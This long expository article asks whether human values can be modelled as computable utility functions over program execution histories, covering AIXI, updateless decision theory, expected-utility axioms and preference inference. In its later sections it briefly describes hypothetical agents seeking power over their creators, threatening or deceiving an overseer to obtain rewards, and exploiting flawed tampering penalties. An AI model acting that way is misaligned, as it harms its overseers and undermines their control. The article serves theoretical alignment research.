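# Can human values be represented as preferences over programs or computable worlds?

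## What it means to value a program

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists use it to describe how an ideal agent chooses. For each option, the agent averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and it picks the option with the highest average. The theory leaves open what an outcome is. Economists usually mean a basket of goods or a sum of money. Some theorists of artificial intelligence want an account of an agent that would work in any universe, so they treat each possible world as a computer program and an outcome as the world's complete history, meaning everything that happens while the program runs. In their theories, an agent's values are a utility function over these histories.

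Most of the discussion goes back to two theories of ideal agents, AIXI and updateless decision theory (UDT). The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. Whether human values fit the same form as these agents' values is a further question, and stating it exactly requires a few ideas from the theory of computation.

### Programs and their runs

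In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square, and a fixed table of rules, called the program, determines which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. The machine alternates between them, writing 0 in the first and 1 in the second and moving right each time, so on a blank tape it prints 010101 and so on without end.

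A complete description of such a machine at a given moment consists of what is on the tape, which square the machine is scanning, and which state it is in. Turing called this a complete configuration. The sequence of complete configurations, from the first step onwards, is the program's execution history. It includes internal states that nobody observes, so it usually contains far more than the program's output.

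A function is computable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer for every input. Addition is computable, and so is testing whether a number is prime. A number with endlessly many decimals, such as π, is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a function can be computable however slow the calculation is. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

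Turing also proved that there are well-defined problems no program can solve. The best-known example today is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. It is closely related to the example Turing used. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

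If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it halt, but waiting can never confirm that a program will run forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls a function lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value. One example is the function that is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest. The estimate is 0 until the program halts and 1 afterwards, and while it is 0 nobody can tell whether it is final. When estimates approach the true value from above as well as from below, the gap between them shows how accurate they are, and the function is computable in the sense just given.

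### A utility function for a small village

The following program is a complete world. It contains a store of grain and two inhabitants, Ana and Ben, whose welfare it represents as numbers.

```
grain = 6
ana = 4
ben = 1
while grain > 0:
    grain = grain - 2
    ana = ana - 1
    ben = ben + 2
print(grain)
```

Each pass through the loop is a day. With the steps inside each day left out, the execution history looks like this:

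| | Grain | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Day 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

A utility function takes this history and returns a number. Someone who cares about total welfare could add both villagers' welfare at the end of each day, which gives 6 + 7 + 8 = 21. Someone who cares about the worst-off could take the lowest welfare that either villager has at the end of any day, which is Ana's 1 on day 3.

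In a modified version of the program, Ana's welfare stays at 4 and Ben's rises by 1 a day. Total welfare is again 21, but the lowest figure is now Ben's 2 on day 1, so a person who cares about the worst-off prefers the new village, while a person who cares about the total is indifferent. Both programs print a single 0. A utility function that depended only on the output could not distinguish the two villages, which is why these theories attach value to the execution history.

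### Why programs

An agent that already knew the laws of physics could have values about the things those laws describe, but the theorists had in mind an agent that starts without that knowledge. If its designers define welfare in terms of particular arrangements of atoms, and the world turns out to be made of something else, the utility function is undefined for the agent's actual world. To avoid this, the function has to cover every world the agent might inhabit, and "every world" needs a precise definition before it can be used in mathematics.

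The phrase "every program" has an exact meaning. That meaning depends little on the choice of programming language, because the formal definitions of step-by-step calculation that Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post developed separately in the 1930s all cover the same functions. Even a world with very simple physics can compute all of these functions. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule about their neighbours, and it can imitate any Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains that the same is true of other such grids with suitable rules.

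*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) argues for defining preferences over programs. An agent's decision procedure is a computation, and the physical universe can be seen as a larger program that runs it. The agent's choice therefore determines how the larger program runs. An agent that does not know which program its universe is needs preferences about all the candidates. Dai observed that if the agent cares about what happens in each program independently of the others, its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility function on each program's execution history.

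The probabilities need a source as well, and the usual one is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, explain it with coin flips. Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program it gets as data, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of an output *x* is the chance that the machine produces it:

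$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine, *p* ranges over programs that stop with output *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. Fair coin flips would directly produce a string of one hundred 1s with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, the same as for any other string of that length. The string is far more probable under the universal prior because a short program prints it.

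The formula gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, following Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that fit the facts, and more weight to simpler hypotheses, following Occam's razor. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because that would require knowing which programs halt. It is only lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below with estimates that converge to it.

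The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, according to MathWorld, but that factor can be large enough to matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case from work by Jan Leike and Hutter, in which a legitimate universal prior makes the agent nearly sure that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine.

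AIXI treats every program that fits its past actions and observations as a candidate for its environment, and weights the candidates by the universal prior. Each observation comes with a numerical reward, and AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* (2018), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu compare the agent to an ideal scientist and add that no program can compute its choices. Theorists still use it as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to define an upper limit on intelligence across all computable environments.

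An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) has a list of world programs it cares about and a utility function over their execution histories. A policy is a complete rule for what to do on each possible input, and the agent picks the policy whose consequences across all those programs are best according to its starting beliefs.

The two theories assign value to different things. AIXI's reward is part of what the agent observes, so it values a world in which people thrive no more than one that only sends it the same signals. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes the problem of designing something like AIXI that cares about an external world and not only about its sensory inputs. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function on the agent's percept history, partly because a reward maximiser would arguably seek power at its creators' expense,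 whatever rewards they chose to give. They suggest in a footnote that this wider class of functions may also be better for modelling human cognition.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that human values are a utility function over programs combines several claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. People have an ordering of outcomes that a utility function can represent.
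2. The outcomes in that ordering are runs of programs.
3. The utility function is computable, or a program can at least approximate it.
4. Every world that matters to people is computable.
5. In any world program, it is possible to pick out the things that people value.

Premise 1 requires that people can compare any two outcomes, that their comparisons contain no cycles, and that their attitudes to risk are consistent in a certain way. None of these requirements involves computers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the premise, arguing that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, and that preferences leave out much of what values mean to the people who hold them.

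Premise 2 is a choice about what the basic objects of value are. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski calls a closely related view "reductive utility". In that view, the basic objects are complete physical configurations of the universe, and a computable function assigns each one a utility. Demski rejects this view but keeps expected utility. A person can therefore have coherent preferences, as premise 1 requires, about something other than complete worlds.

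Runs that never end create a problem for premise 3. Suppose someone wants the village never to run out of grain, and assigns a history the value 1 if the grain lasts forever and 0 if it runs out. In a more complicated village, where the weather changes and the store rises and falls, no finite stretch of history confirms that the value is 1. Although the wish is easy to understand, no program can compute this function from the history, or even approach it from below.

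Premise 4 is about the worlds themselves. The success of Turing's definition shows that programs capture what people can calculate, but showing that they capture everything a universe could do requires a further argument. Dai did not rely on such an argument. *Towards a New Decision Theory* is written in terms of programs for simplicity but allows for universes that no program computes, and one of Dai's listed motives for UDT was to avoid assuming that our universe is computable.

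Premise 5 was easy to meet in the village example because the program has a variable named after Ana. An equivalent program could instead store the sum and the difference of the two welfare levels. It would start with 5 and 3, add 1 to the sum and subtract 3 from the difference each day, and go through the same events, but none of its variables would hold Ana's welfare. Real worlds are presumably even further from having such labels. In the Game of Life, a pattern called the glider appears to crawl across the grid while, as Eric Steinhart points out in *The Existence of Software*, every cell stays where it is. Someone who valued gliders would need a rule for recognising them in a long record of cells switching on and off. Valuing people likewise requires a rule for recognising them, in programs whose physics may look nothing like ours. Dai described faithfully translating preferences about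 the physical universe into preferences about a program as a major open problem.

### Whether it exists and whether anyone could state it

Such a utility function exists if some assignment of numbers to runs matches what a person values. Whether anyone could write it down or have a machine learn it is a separate question.

Many mathematical functions exist that no program computes. One example is the function that gives 1 to programs that stop and 0 to the others, which exists because each program either stops or does not. A function can also be computable without anyone knowing which program computes it. For example, suppose a function always returns 1 if there is life elsewhere in the galaxy and always returns 0 if there is none. Either "return 1" or "return 0" computes it, but nobody knows which. In the same way, all five premises could be true of a person's values even if nobody could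 find the program that computes them.

The theories of ideal agents do not help with this, because they take the utility function as given. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) lists the utility function, the programs and their possible histories among the things one must supply before a UDT algorithm is defined.

Vladimir Nesov argued in a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that people use their preferences all the time but cannot state them, because the whole is too big for anyone to know explicitly. An engineer, by contrast, can hand a calculation to a computer because the engineer can state the problem. Human preferences could still exist in explicit form inside a computer, but programmers could not enter them by hand. Learning them from behaviour might get around that, but behaviour reflects people's mistakes as well as their values, so a learner needs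 some way to tell the two apart.

Nesov's point is a strong objection to any plan that depends on someone writing out a utility function. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the function exists, because most speakers follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it. An argument that the function doesn't exist has to show that there is nothing definite to state, for instance because people's preferences conflict or have gaps that no amount of reflection would fill.

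## Whether people have preferences that a computable utility function can represent

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the four conditions, or axioms.

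1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone offered a week by the sea or a week in the mountains likes one of them more, or likes both equally.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than juice, would rather have tea than juice.
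3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which of them the person prefers. Someone who prefers apple pie to cheesecake also prefers a 50% chance of apple pie to a 50% chance of cheesecake, if the alternative in both cases is that the café is shut.
4. The Archimedean axiom, also called continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Most people would drive across town to collect £100, although the drive carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash. They would refuse if the risk were large, and somewhere in between is a risk at which driving and staying at home are equally good.

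If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* that ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability:

$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

The *x*<sub>i</sub> are the outcomes, *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are their probabilities under A and B, and ⪰ means "is at least as good as". Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives proofs of existence and uniqueness that a computer has checked line by line. Any dispute about premise 1 is therefore about whether people satisfy the axioms.

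### Calculating the numbers

The classical theorem guarantees that every outcome has a utility but gives no general method for calculating it, and sometimes no such method exists. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) showed that Debreu's theorem, a related result about preferences among sure outcomes, can fail when everything has to be computable.

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (*Synthese*, 2025), the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild proves a positive result for preferences among lotteries. The theorem allows infinitely many outcomes, as long as a countable set of simple outcomes approximates all the others. Real numbers meet this condition, and so do infinite strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode execution histories. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, and its probabilities are fractions.

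Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation "computable continuous" if it meets two requirements. First, a strict preference must survive sufficiently small changes to the gambles. Second, for every simple gamble, one program must be able to list everything strictly better and another everything strictly worse. There are too many gambles to list individually, so the programs list regions, each containing all the gambles within some distance of a simple one. The programs only have to confirm strict preferences, so the search can run forever if two gambles are equally good.

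The main result is that a computable continuous relation that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a computable utility function. The proof measures utilities by comparing outcomes with simple gambles. In the village from the previous section, let famine have utility 0 and plenty have utility 1. A gamble that gives plenty with probability *q*, and famine otherwise, then has utility *q*. To find the utility of a lean year, a program compares it with these gambles for every fraction *q*, running all the comparisons in parallel, a few steps at a time. If it finds that the lean year is better than the gamble with *q* = 0.6 and worse than the one with *q* = 0.7, the utility lies between those numbers. Further comparisons narrow the range. If the utility is exactly 0.65, the comparison with that gamble never finishes, but the comparisons on either side of it do, and they are enough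 to compute the utility to any requested accuracy.

The program needs one more step for outcomes better than plenty or worse than famine. A golden age, for example, has a utility above 3 if a one-third chance of it, with famine otherwise, is better than plenty for certain. If an outcome is worse than famine, the program mixes it with plenty and compares the mixture with famine.

Lopez-Wild also proved a partial converse. A computable utility function yields a computable continuous preference relation if the space of outcomes is computably compact, meaning that whenever an infinite list of regions covers the space, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. The space of infinite strings over a finite alphabet has this property, and such strings can encode any execution history. So if preferences over histories satisfy the axioms, they have a computable utility function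 exactly when programs can list the strict preferences in the required way.

Whether the converse holds without compactness, for example when the outcomes are all the real numbers, is an open question. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, and Lopez-Wild left a computable version of it for later work. *Computable Qualitative Probability* (Lopez-Wild), a companion paper, does part of this by computing numerical probabilities from judgements about which events are more likely.

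### Why a computable utility function is continuous

A utility function *U* on infinite histories is continuous if a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. In symbols, for every history *h* and every ε > 0 there is an *n* such that |*U*(*h*) − *U*(*h′*)| ≤ ε for every history *h′* that agrees with *h* on the first *n* symbols. This condition differs from the Archimedean axiom, which is about mixing outcomes with different probabilities.

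Lopez-Wild cites a fundamental theorem of computable analysis, that all computable functions are continuous. To prove this for histories, suppose a program computes *U* and we ask it for *U*(*h*) to within ε/2. It stops after finitely many steps, so it reads nothing past the first *n* symbols of *h*, for some *n*. Let *r* be its answer. Given any *h′* with the same first *n* symbols, the program goes through the same steps and again answers *r*. Both *U*(*h*) and *U*(*h′*) are within ε/2 of *r*, so they are within ε of each other.

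The wish that the village never run out of grain fails this test, because however long the grain has lasted, it could still run out the next day. Also giving the program the world's source code would not help in general, because determining whether the grain ever runs out can be as hard as the halting problem. Yet the wish satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since "1 if the grain lasts, 0 if it runs out" is a utility function. A person's preferences can therefore satisfy premise 1 but not premise 3.

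Continuity alone does not make a function computable either. Suppose each history opens with the text of some program, and the history's utility is 1 if that program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The opening determines the utility, so the function is continuous, but no program can compute it.

### Gaps in the ranking

All of this assumes that people can rank any two options or judge them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a career in the military and a career as a priest, who prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. If the two careers were equally good to this person, a slightly higher military salary would make them prefer the military. For many people it wouldn't, although they would prefer the better-paid military job to the original one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a harder case, the choice between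 staying poor in a democracy and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Some think one option is better or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell which. On that view the ranking is complete, so such cases don't refute premise 1. Others think "better" is too vague to settle the matter, or that the options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang argues that the options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity.

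Experiments find incomplete preferences even in choices about money, where comparison ought to be easy. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had people rank gambles and paid them according to preferences estimated from the rankings. About 40% expressed incomplete preferences, though not often. Inconsistencies and reversals were more common when people were forced to choose. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects made choices that fit a model with incomplete preferences but not models with complete ones. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that more flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain choices that violate expected utility theory.

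The preferences people express also depend on how an experimenter asks about them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on options that differed in two respects. When 104 subjects chose directly between two options, 48% picked a certain one. Another 170 subjects instead adjusted one option until the two seemed equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the option the 48% had picked. People may have no settled preference between the options, or at least one of the methods may distort a preference they do have.

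These findings are good evidence that people's preferences have gaps when they are asked about them, but weaker evidence that the gaps would survive a lifetime of thought. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad 2023) models this difference by letting preferences depend on what a person has observed or worked out so far. More information can fill a gap, so a person can never conclude for good that two options are not comparable. But the gap may stay open forever if the comparison depends on a claim that no finite amount of evidence can confirm. The classical expected utility theorem fails in this setting. Prasad restores it by also assuming that the person either strictly prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent among all of them, and that it is possible to establish which.

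### Representing a person by several utility functions

The usual way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person counts A as at least as good as B if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, the person "reserves a judgment", as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) puts it. Robert Aumann proposed an early version in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that suitably continuous incomplete preferences over lotteries have such a representation. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes the functions in the set as the ones a person finds plausible candidates for their own preferences.

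Two functions are enough for the example of the careers, with army chaplain added as a compromise:

| | Soldier | Better-paid soldier | Army chaplain | Priest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 12 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Second function | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

Both functions rank the better-paid soldier above the ordinary soldier, but only one function ranks the soldiers above the priest, so the gap remains after the pay rise.

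The main drawback is that the representation no longer determines what to choose. Suppose someone can become a soldier, a chaplain or a priest. Maximality permits an option unless some other option is better according to every function, so all three careers are permissible. E-admissibility is stricter. It permits an option only if it is best according to at least one function, which excludes the chaplain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several more rules, and the preferences do not determine which rule to use.

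Incomplete preferences can also lead someone into a loss over time. A better-paid soldier could become a priest and later an ordinary soldier, ending up worse off by both utility functions even though neither switch alone was worse by both. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would avoid this, because switching twice is a worse policy by both functions than never switching.

If finitely many computable utility functions represent an incomplete ranking, a program can confirm that one gamble is strictly better than another on all of them. But Lopez-Wild's theorem assumes completeness, so it doesn't guarantee that computable functions can represent an incomplete ranking, even if a program can list its strict preferences.

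### Priorities, fairness and changes of mind

Some people hold that certain values always come first. Someone who thinks no amount of money could justify any risk to a child's life violates the Archimedean axiom, because no mixture of riches and the child's death is exactly as good as the status quo. A list of numbers can represent such priorities. The first number measures safety and the second measures wealth, and wealth matters only when two options are equally safe.

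This repair makes the second value almost irrelevant. Nearly every action slightly changes the risk to somebody's life, so exact ties in safety hardly ever occur. A program also has no general way to confirm a tie. Two numbers that agree to any finite accuracy may still differ at a later digit, so when two options do tie, the program may never get as far as comparing wealth. Most people who profess such a priority still drive their children to the shops, so in practice they give safety a very large weight, which an ordinary utility function can represent.

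Preferences for fairness seem to violate the independence axiom. Suppose a village has one portion of grain left, and it would be equally good for Ana or Ben to eat it. Many people would still rather draw lots than simply hand the grain to Ana. According to the axiom, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them, so the preference for drawing lots is irrational. The standard reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ana eats after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ana eats because someone picked her", and a person may value the two differently. Utility functions over execution histories allow this automatically, because the history includes the draw. But the axiom then excludes very little, since almost any pattern of choices is consistent with it if outcomes can include whatever the person cares about.

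Defining utility over whole histories also makes some other values easier to represent. Many AI systems use reward functions, which score each state and action separately and add up the scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that such functions cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise unless each state includes a record of what was promised. A utility function over whole histories doesn't need this added record, because the history already includes the promise.

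People also change their minds. Someone may want adventure at twenty and security at sixty, and each preference could be coherent. A utility function over histories can account for both by scoring a life according to how well each period goes by the standards the person held at the time. But the function then needs relative weights for the wishes of the younger and older selves, and the person may have no view about those weights at either age, just as they may have no view about how two careers compare.

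### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the more basic objection that people work out their preferences from values, so a list of preferences omits their reasons. A preference is a thin concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which describe something as well as praise it. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and finally decides using a ranking that may be incomplete.

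This matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn a person's values from examples. A system given only the fact that someone preferred one film to another can't predict what they would think of a third. The complaint has less force against the claim that a utility function exists. A function defined on every possible history covers every new case, and it can assign its numbers by evaluating honesty and beauty in turn. The paper's examples of applying thick concepts are all computations. To judge whether someone was helpful, for instance, one estimates the other person's goals and checks whether the action furthered them. The obstacle is the weighing stage, where the ranking may be incomplete.

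The paper also considers how much computation it takes to evaluate a preference. For example, a person could prefer road networks that allow a delivery round below a certain length, but checking whether a large network qualifies is notoriously hard. This preference is computable in the sense premise 3 requires, but the person might never find out how well a given world satisfies it.

### What behaviour can reveal

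The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences, but an observer sees only behaviour, which includes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong studied how much behaviour alone can reveal about what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which contains the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's skills and biases. The person's policy is π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π perfectly and tries to recover *R*.

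Inferring a person's reward function from their behavior is impossible without further assumptions, because for every reward function there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. Suppose Ana shares her grain with Ben. She may care about Ben and plan well. She may want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want only to perform the actions she performs. She may even hate Ben and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her goals. All four accounts fit everything she does and would ever do. Whatever an agent does to try to serve Ana's goals, some reward function consistent with her behavior makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

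Scientists normally choose among such surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and proved that preferring simplicity in this sense does not help. Given a program for Ana's policy, it takes only a few more instructions to describe her as having no goals, or as wanting only to do what she does, so these explanations are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goals and the planner, which turns a kind and competent Ana into a hateful and incompetent one, also takes only a few instructions. These results hold for any programming language in which those instructions are short.

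They also argued that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of a person's biases is. They offered this as a conjecture, and there is a serious objection to it. An explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour may compute it from her actual goals. The absurd explanations, which are built on top of her policy, would then be slightly longer than the true one.

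Despite this objection, simplicity is not enough to rule out the reversed explanation. Under the universal prior, a reversed account that is two bits longer than the original has a quarter of its weight. Observing more behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. Odds of four to one that depend on the choice of programming language are weak grounds for concluding that Ana cares about Ben.

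Most replies accept that assumptions are needed and propose some. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory, so that many of their errors are sensible shortcuts. This would rule out an Ana who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered the idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Other researchers assume a particular model of how people choose and study what behaviour reveals about preferences under that model. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some ambiguity about the reward function remains even then, though observing people in several environments reduces it in some settings.

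People read each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Their theorem therefore limits what an observer can learn from behaviour, but Ana could still have a definite utility function. The theorem is a bigger problem for the view that a person's values are nothing more than their behaviour, because on that view there would be no fact about whether Ana loves Ben or hates him.

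### If brains are computable

One argument for premise 3 comes from Lopez-Wild, who thinks that human beings are most likely computable agents and takes this to mean that their utility functions must be computable. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski considers a similar argument but does not find it convincing. It holds that an agent must be able to calculate with its utility function, and could not do so if no program computed it.

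If a program could simulate a brain, it would reproduce every choice the person makes and every judgement they express. No one could then reliably say, for every possible village, whether its grain will last forever. But a person makes only finitely many judgements in a lifetime, and a program could store them all in a table. If any utility function fits that table, infinitely many do, some computable and others not.

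A brain can also aim at something it cannot compute. For example, no program can test in general whether a supply of grain will last forever. Someone can still want this, because the wish is a finite thought, and can act on it sensibly through computable steps such as storing seed, repairing the roof and, in simple cases, proving that the supply will last. The same is true of an engineer who wants a piece of software never to freeze.

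Defenders of premise 3 could answer that the wish is only a rough summary, and that the person's real utility function is whatever their brain would compute if someone described a world to it. A brain can take in only a finite part of an infinite history, so this function would be continuous. It would also include the brain's errors, such as its tendency to answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

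To remove the errors, one could define a person's values as the judgements they would settle on after unlimited reflection. These judgements might not be computable, even if a program can calculate what the person would think after any given number of years. Similarly, each of the estimates for the halting problem in the previous section is easy to compute, but no program computes the answers they settle on. A brain with a fixed amount of memory would eventually start to repeat itself, which a simulation could detect. But a person who could keep adding to their notes might never repeat themselves, and there might be no way to calculate which of their opinions were final.

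## Where a universal agent's utility function can be attached

A utility function's input limits what an agent can care about. Values enter the formula for AIXI in one place, which in Hutter's original version holds a sum of rewards. Theorists have tried replacing that sum with a function of everything the agent does and observes, and with one that also depends on the hidden states of each program the agent considers possible.

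### The AIXI formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action *a* and the environment returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. An agent that lives for *m* steps and has reached step *k* chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

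The formula is easiest to read from right to left. In the last sum, *q* ranges over programs that might be the environment, each weighted by the universal prior. The sum includes a program only if it returns exactly the percepts *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>m</sub> when it receives the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>. Because these sequences include the steps already taken, each new percept eliminates the programs that would have returned a different one, and this is the only way AIXI learns.

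The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, the sums and maxima alternate because the agent plans backwards from its last step. For each possible last action, it multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that would lead to that reward, adds up the results for all possible percepts, and keeps the best action. It then does the same for the step before, assuming it will act in the best way later. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the largest total.

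Suppose one step remains and two programs fit the past, one with four times the weight of the other. Going left earns a reward of 1 in the heavier program and 0 in the lighter one, while going right earns 0 and 3 respectively. Left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI goes left. Dividing both scores by the total weight, 5, would give the expected rewards but would not change which is larger.

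### Valuing what the agent does and sees

In 2012 Anja Heinisch proposed replacing the bracket with a utility function *u*(*a*<sub>1:m</sub>, *e*<sub>1:m</sub>) on the agent's whole percept history. Heinisch gave the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. Because the reward gives it a reason only to get the button pressed, a clever enough agent could threaten or deceive Bob, or have someone more compliant take over the job, instead of doing what Bob wants.

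A sum of rewards is one possible *u*, so the new agent can have any goal that AIXI can have, and many others. For example, it can value a pattern that shows up only over a long period. But someone has to specify *u* for every possible history in advance, whereas a person watching the agent can hand out rewards one at a time.

*u* still takes only the agent's actions and observations as input. Alex Mennen, who replied to Heinisch the same year, pointed out that such a function could penalise actions that look like tampering with the agent's inputs. But the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty, so the penalty would have to be perfect.

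### Valuing the hidden states of a program

Mennen's alternative begins with a small piece of algebra. All the programs in the last sum return the same percepts, so the total reward is the same for all of them, and one can move it inside the sum. There it stands next to an individual program, and one can replace it with a utility that depends on that program:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

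A program *q* and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens. To evaluate the utility function *U*, one can run *q* on those actions and read its complete execution history, including variables that never affect a percept.

Two programs could fit everything that an agent in a sealed room will ever observe. People live outside the room in the first program but not in the second. If the first program is two bits shorter, it has four times the weight. An agent that cares about people can assign the first program a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, even though it will never find out which one it inhabits.

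### The two forms produce the same choices

Heinisch proved that the two kinds of function have equal expressive power. For every agent of one kind there is an agent of the other kind that always acts in the same way. Given a percept function *u*, it is enough to let *U*(*q*, *a*) be the value that *u* assigns to the history *q* produces. In the other direction, one averages *U* over the programs that fit the history, with their prior weights:

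$$u(a_{1:m},e_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_q U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Both sums run over the programs that return *e*<sub>1:m</sub> in response to *a*<sub>1:m</sub>. The AIXI formula multiplies *u* by the total weight of those programs, which cancels the denominator and leaves Mennen's sum, so every plan has the same expected utility in both.

For the sealed room, the average is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.8. This number mixes what the agent values with what it believes. If the two programs swapped weights, the percept utility would fall to 0.2, although the agent would care about people as much as before. An agent that was certain that there were people outside and valued their existence at 0.8 would also have a percept utility of 0.8. The prior depends on the choice of universal machine, so a percept utility function that represents fixed values has to change whenever the machine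 does.

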